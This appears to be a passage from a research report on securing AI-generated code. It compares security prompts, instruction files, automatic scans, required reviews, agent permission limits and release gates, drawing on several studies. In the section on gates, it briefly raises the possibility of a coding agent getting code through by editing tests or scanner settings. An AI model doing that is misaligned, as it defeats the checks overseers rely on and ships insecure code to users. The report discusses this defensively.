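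Naming the packages in the request might prevent most of this problem. Three packages, including one version of bcrypt, accounted for all of the high-severity warnings that came only from newly added packages. Applications that used at least one of the three averaged 5.1 high-severity warnings. Twelve applications met the same requirements with alternatives and had none. But the agents chose the packages themselves and twelve is a small sample, so an experiment would have to confirm that naming packages helps.

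The extra paragraph also asked for more work in general, so the experiment can't show how much of the effect came from the wording about security. Andročec suggests comparing it with an unrelated paragraph of the same length. Adding the security paragraph raised Claude Code's median time to build an application from 180 to 350 seconds, and Codex's from 129 to 168.

#### Where such requests did little

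Other tests have produced mixed results. Andročec cites a study by Kharma and colleagues of five models and four programming languages, in which security prompts changed the types of flaw but didn't significantly reduce the number of flaws. In BaxBench, the benchmark of web back ends, a general security reminder helped models that reason step by step before answering, but not others. In the original SusVibes test, which used tasks from real projects, hints about the vulnerability didn't solve the problem either.

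Andročec argues that an instruction works best when an agent builds an application from scratch and can choose its settings. An agent that changes an existing project inherits many of those choices. This fits the SusVibes result, but it can't be the whole explanation, because a one-sentence reminder substantially improved the scores of three of the four agents that Wu and colleagues retested on real projects. Newer agents may follow such reminders better.

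The outcome also depends on what researchers count. For example, adding missing headers can greatly reduce the number of problems a scanner finds without stopping any of the attacks in an exploit test.

Older models usually did not raise security on their own. *Do LLMs Consider Security?* (Sajadi, Le and colleagues, 2025) tested Claude 3, GPT-4 and Llama 3 on programming questions that contained vulnerable code. The models warned about the flaw in 12.6% to 40% of cases, depending on the model and the set of questions. One question was about stray characters after web addresses in a file. All three models fixed those, but none mentioned that the code turned off the check of a website's identity certificate, which could let an attacker intercept the connection.

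Sajadi and colleagues found that adding a phrase such as "Address security vulnerabilities" to the request helped somewhat in a sample of 50 questions. Adding the results of a static analysis of the code produced significantly safer answers. With this second method, a developer doesn't have to know which flaw to ask about, but the analysis tool has to detect it.

#### Instructions that nobody has to remember

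Many coding tools read a file of standing instructions before each task. OpenSSF (2025), an industry group for open-source software security, recommends putting security instructions in these files and keeping them concise, specific and actionable. Some of the engineers Bappy and colleagues interviewed had already written their own security templates.

A standing instruction applies even when the developer has forgotten about security or thinks the AI needs no reminder. Its effect still depends on the agent, so a company can't treat the instruction file as proof that the code is secure. The company could use a shorter file for simple pages than for applications with logins, so that the agent doesn't add unneeded packages.

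### Scans, reviews and permissions

A check is a *gate* if code can't ship without passing it. For example, an automatic scan is a gate if the company's release software blocks any change with a high-severity finding. Unlike a warning or an instruction, a gate doesn't leave the final decision to a developer or an AI.

#### Automatic scans

Automatic checks can change what developers do across many projects. GitHub began showing security alerts to open-source projects in 2017 and later added security updates and code scanning. *The Effectiveness of Security Interventions on GitHub* analysed security-related changes across the full history of more than 50,000 projects. All three measures had a significant positive effect, though some worked much better than others. The study measured how projects responded to these services in general and did not test whether a scan made AI-written code safe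 enough to release.

A gate has to allow some findings. Each of Andročec's 400 applications had at least three, even after he set aside likely false alarms, so a rule that allowed none would have blocked them all. The applications whose requests contained the security paragraph had about half as many serious flaws in their own code, but a rule against high-severity findings might have blocked more of them than of the others because of the extra packages.

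False alarms make checking take longer. Andročec classed 832 of the original 7,553 findings, or 11%, as likely false. He looked only for a few known kinds of false alarm, so the true share was probably higher. At five minutes per finding, a person would need about an hour and a half to check an average application, which an agent had built in three minutes.

#### Required reviews

The experiment by Yardim and colleagues included something close to a required review. After the first submission, the researchers told 41 developers who had left passwords unprotected to store them securely, and 35 submitted a new version. The average score rose from 1.3 to 5.2 in the group without initial instructions and from 0.3 to 3.4 in the group told only to use AI.

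These gains are probably larger than an ordinary review would achieve, because the researchers already knew which flaw to look for, while a colleague reviewing a whole application has to find it. Requiring an approval also doesn't ensure that anyone reads the code. In Skitka's flight experiment, the word "Verify" beside each recommendation made no significant difference to people's errors.

A gate also delays security fixes. If a company releases 50 a year and each waits two days for approval, the delays add up to 100 more days of exposure for its users. A faster route for urgent fixes would shorten the wait, but developers might start to call ordinary changes urgent.

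#### Limits on an agent's permissions

A company can also limit what an agent can do, as Replit did when it separated development databases from live ones. Some engineers in Bappy and colleagues' study restricted their agents' permissions themselves, but the researchers didn't measure how much harm this prevented.

Such limits protect the systems around the agent more than the code it writes. An agent without access to real data can still write a page that shows customers each other's invoices. One useful exception is a rule that the agent may install only packages the company has approved, which would address the side effect that Andročec found. But if the list of approved packages is too short, the agent may write its own code for a job such as password hashing, which is usually riskier than using a well-tested package.

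### Whether a gate works when beliefs stay wrong

Six of the developers in Yardim and colleagues' experiment refused to fix their programs because they believed the passwords were already safe. All six programs used Base64, which rewrites data in a different set of characters that anyone can convert back. More explanation might have changed their minds, but if a company's release software had rejected programs that store passwords in Base64, the six would have had to change the code even if they still believed the passwords were safe.

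A gate also helps when developers have no false belief to correct. Some already doubt AI-written code but don't always check it, and an automatic scan runs even when they are in a hurry.

Beliefs still matter because people decide which gates to install and when to make exceptions. A manager who thinks AI-written code is safe may exempt it from review, and a developer who thinks so may mark a correct finding as a false alarm. A gate is therefore more reliable if the person who wants to release a change can't waive the check, and if an agent can't get its code through by editing the tests or the scanner's settings.

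#### Overtrust in a passed scan

Passing a scan could make people too confident in the code. Suppose reviewers catch 50 of every 100 flaws. The company then adds a scanner that catches 40% of all flaws, regardless of which ones the reviewers notice:

| What reviewers do after the scan | Share of flaws they catch | Flaws shipped out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Read as carefully as before | 50% | 50 × 0.6 = 30 |
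| Relax somewhat | 30% | 70 × 0.6 = 42 |
| Hardly read the code | 10% | 90 × 0.6 = 54 |

Without the scanner, 50 flaws would ship, so the company still benefits if reviewers relax somewhat. It loses only if the share they catch drops below about 17%. But scanners and reviewers often catch the same obvious flaws. If reviewers would have caught everything the scanner finds, the scanner stops no additional flaws, and any drop in their attention leaves the company worse off.

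None of these experiments measured how much reviewers relax after a scan. Skitka's study gives some reason for concern, because students with an automated aid missed far more of the events that the aid failed to announce than students without an aid did. Reviewers who see a passed scan may similarly miss flaws that the scanner can't detect.

A clean report may also mean that the scanner checked very little. In Andročec's experiment, the scanners that inspected code reported an average of 7.3 findings per JavaScript application and 0.6 per PHP application. This doesn't show that the PHP code was safer, because none of his tools checked PHP dependencies for known vulnerabilities, and the specialised PHP scanner produced four findings across 60 applications. The scanners that probed running programs worked the same way for every language and found about 11 problems per application in each language.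 A manager who saw only the code scanners' reports could easily have concluded that PHP was the safest choice.

Software can spread the same mistake through compliance documents by copying a partial scan report from one answer to others. Kekatos and colleagues compared 13 compliance tools, partly by whether they flag contradictions between people's answers and the tools' own measurements. They note that automatic monitoring works well for technical controls, such as who can access a system, and poorly for things like staff training. Even for technical controls, the software can catch the mistake only if it has information about what the scan left out.
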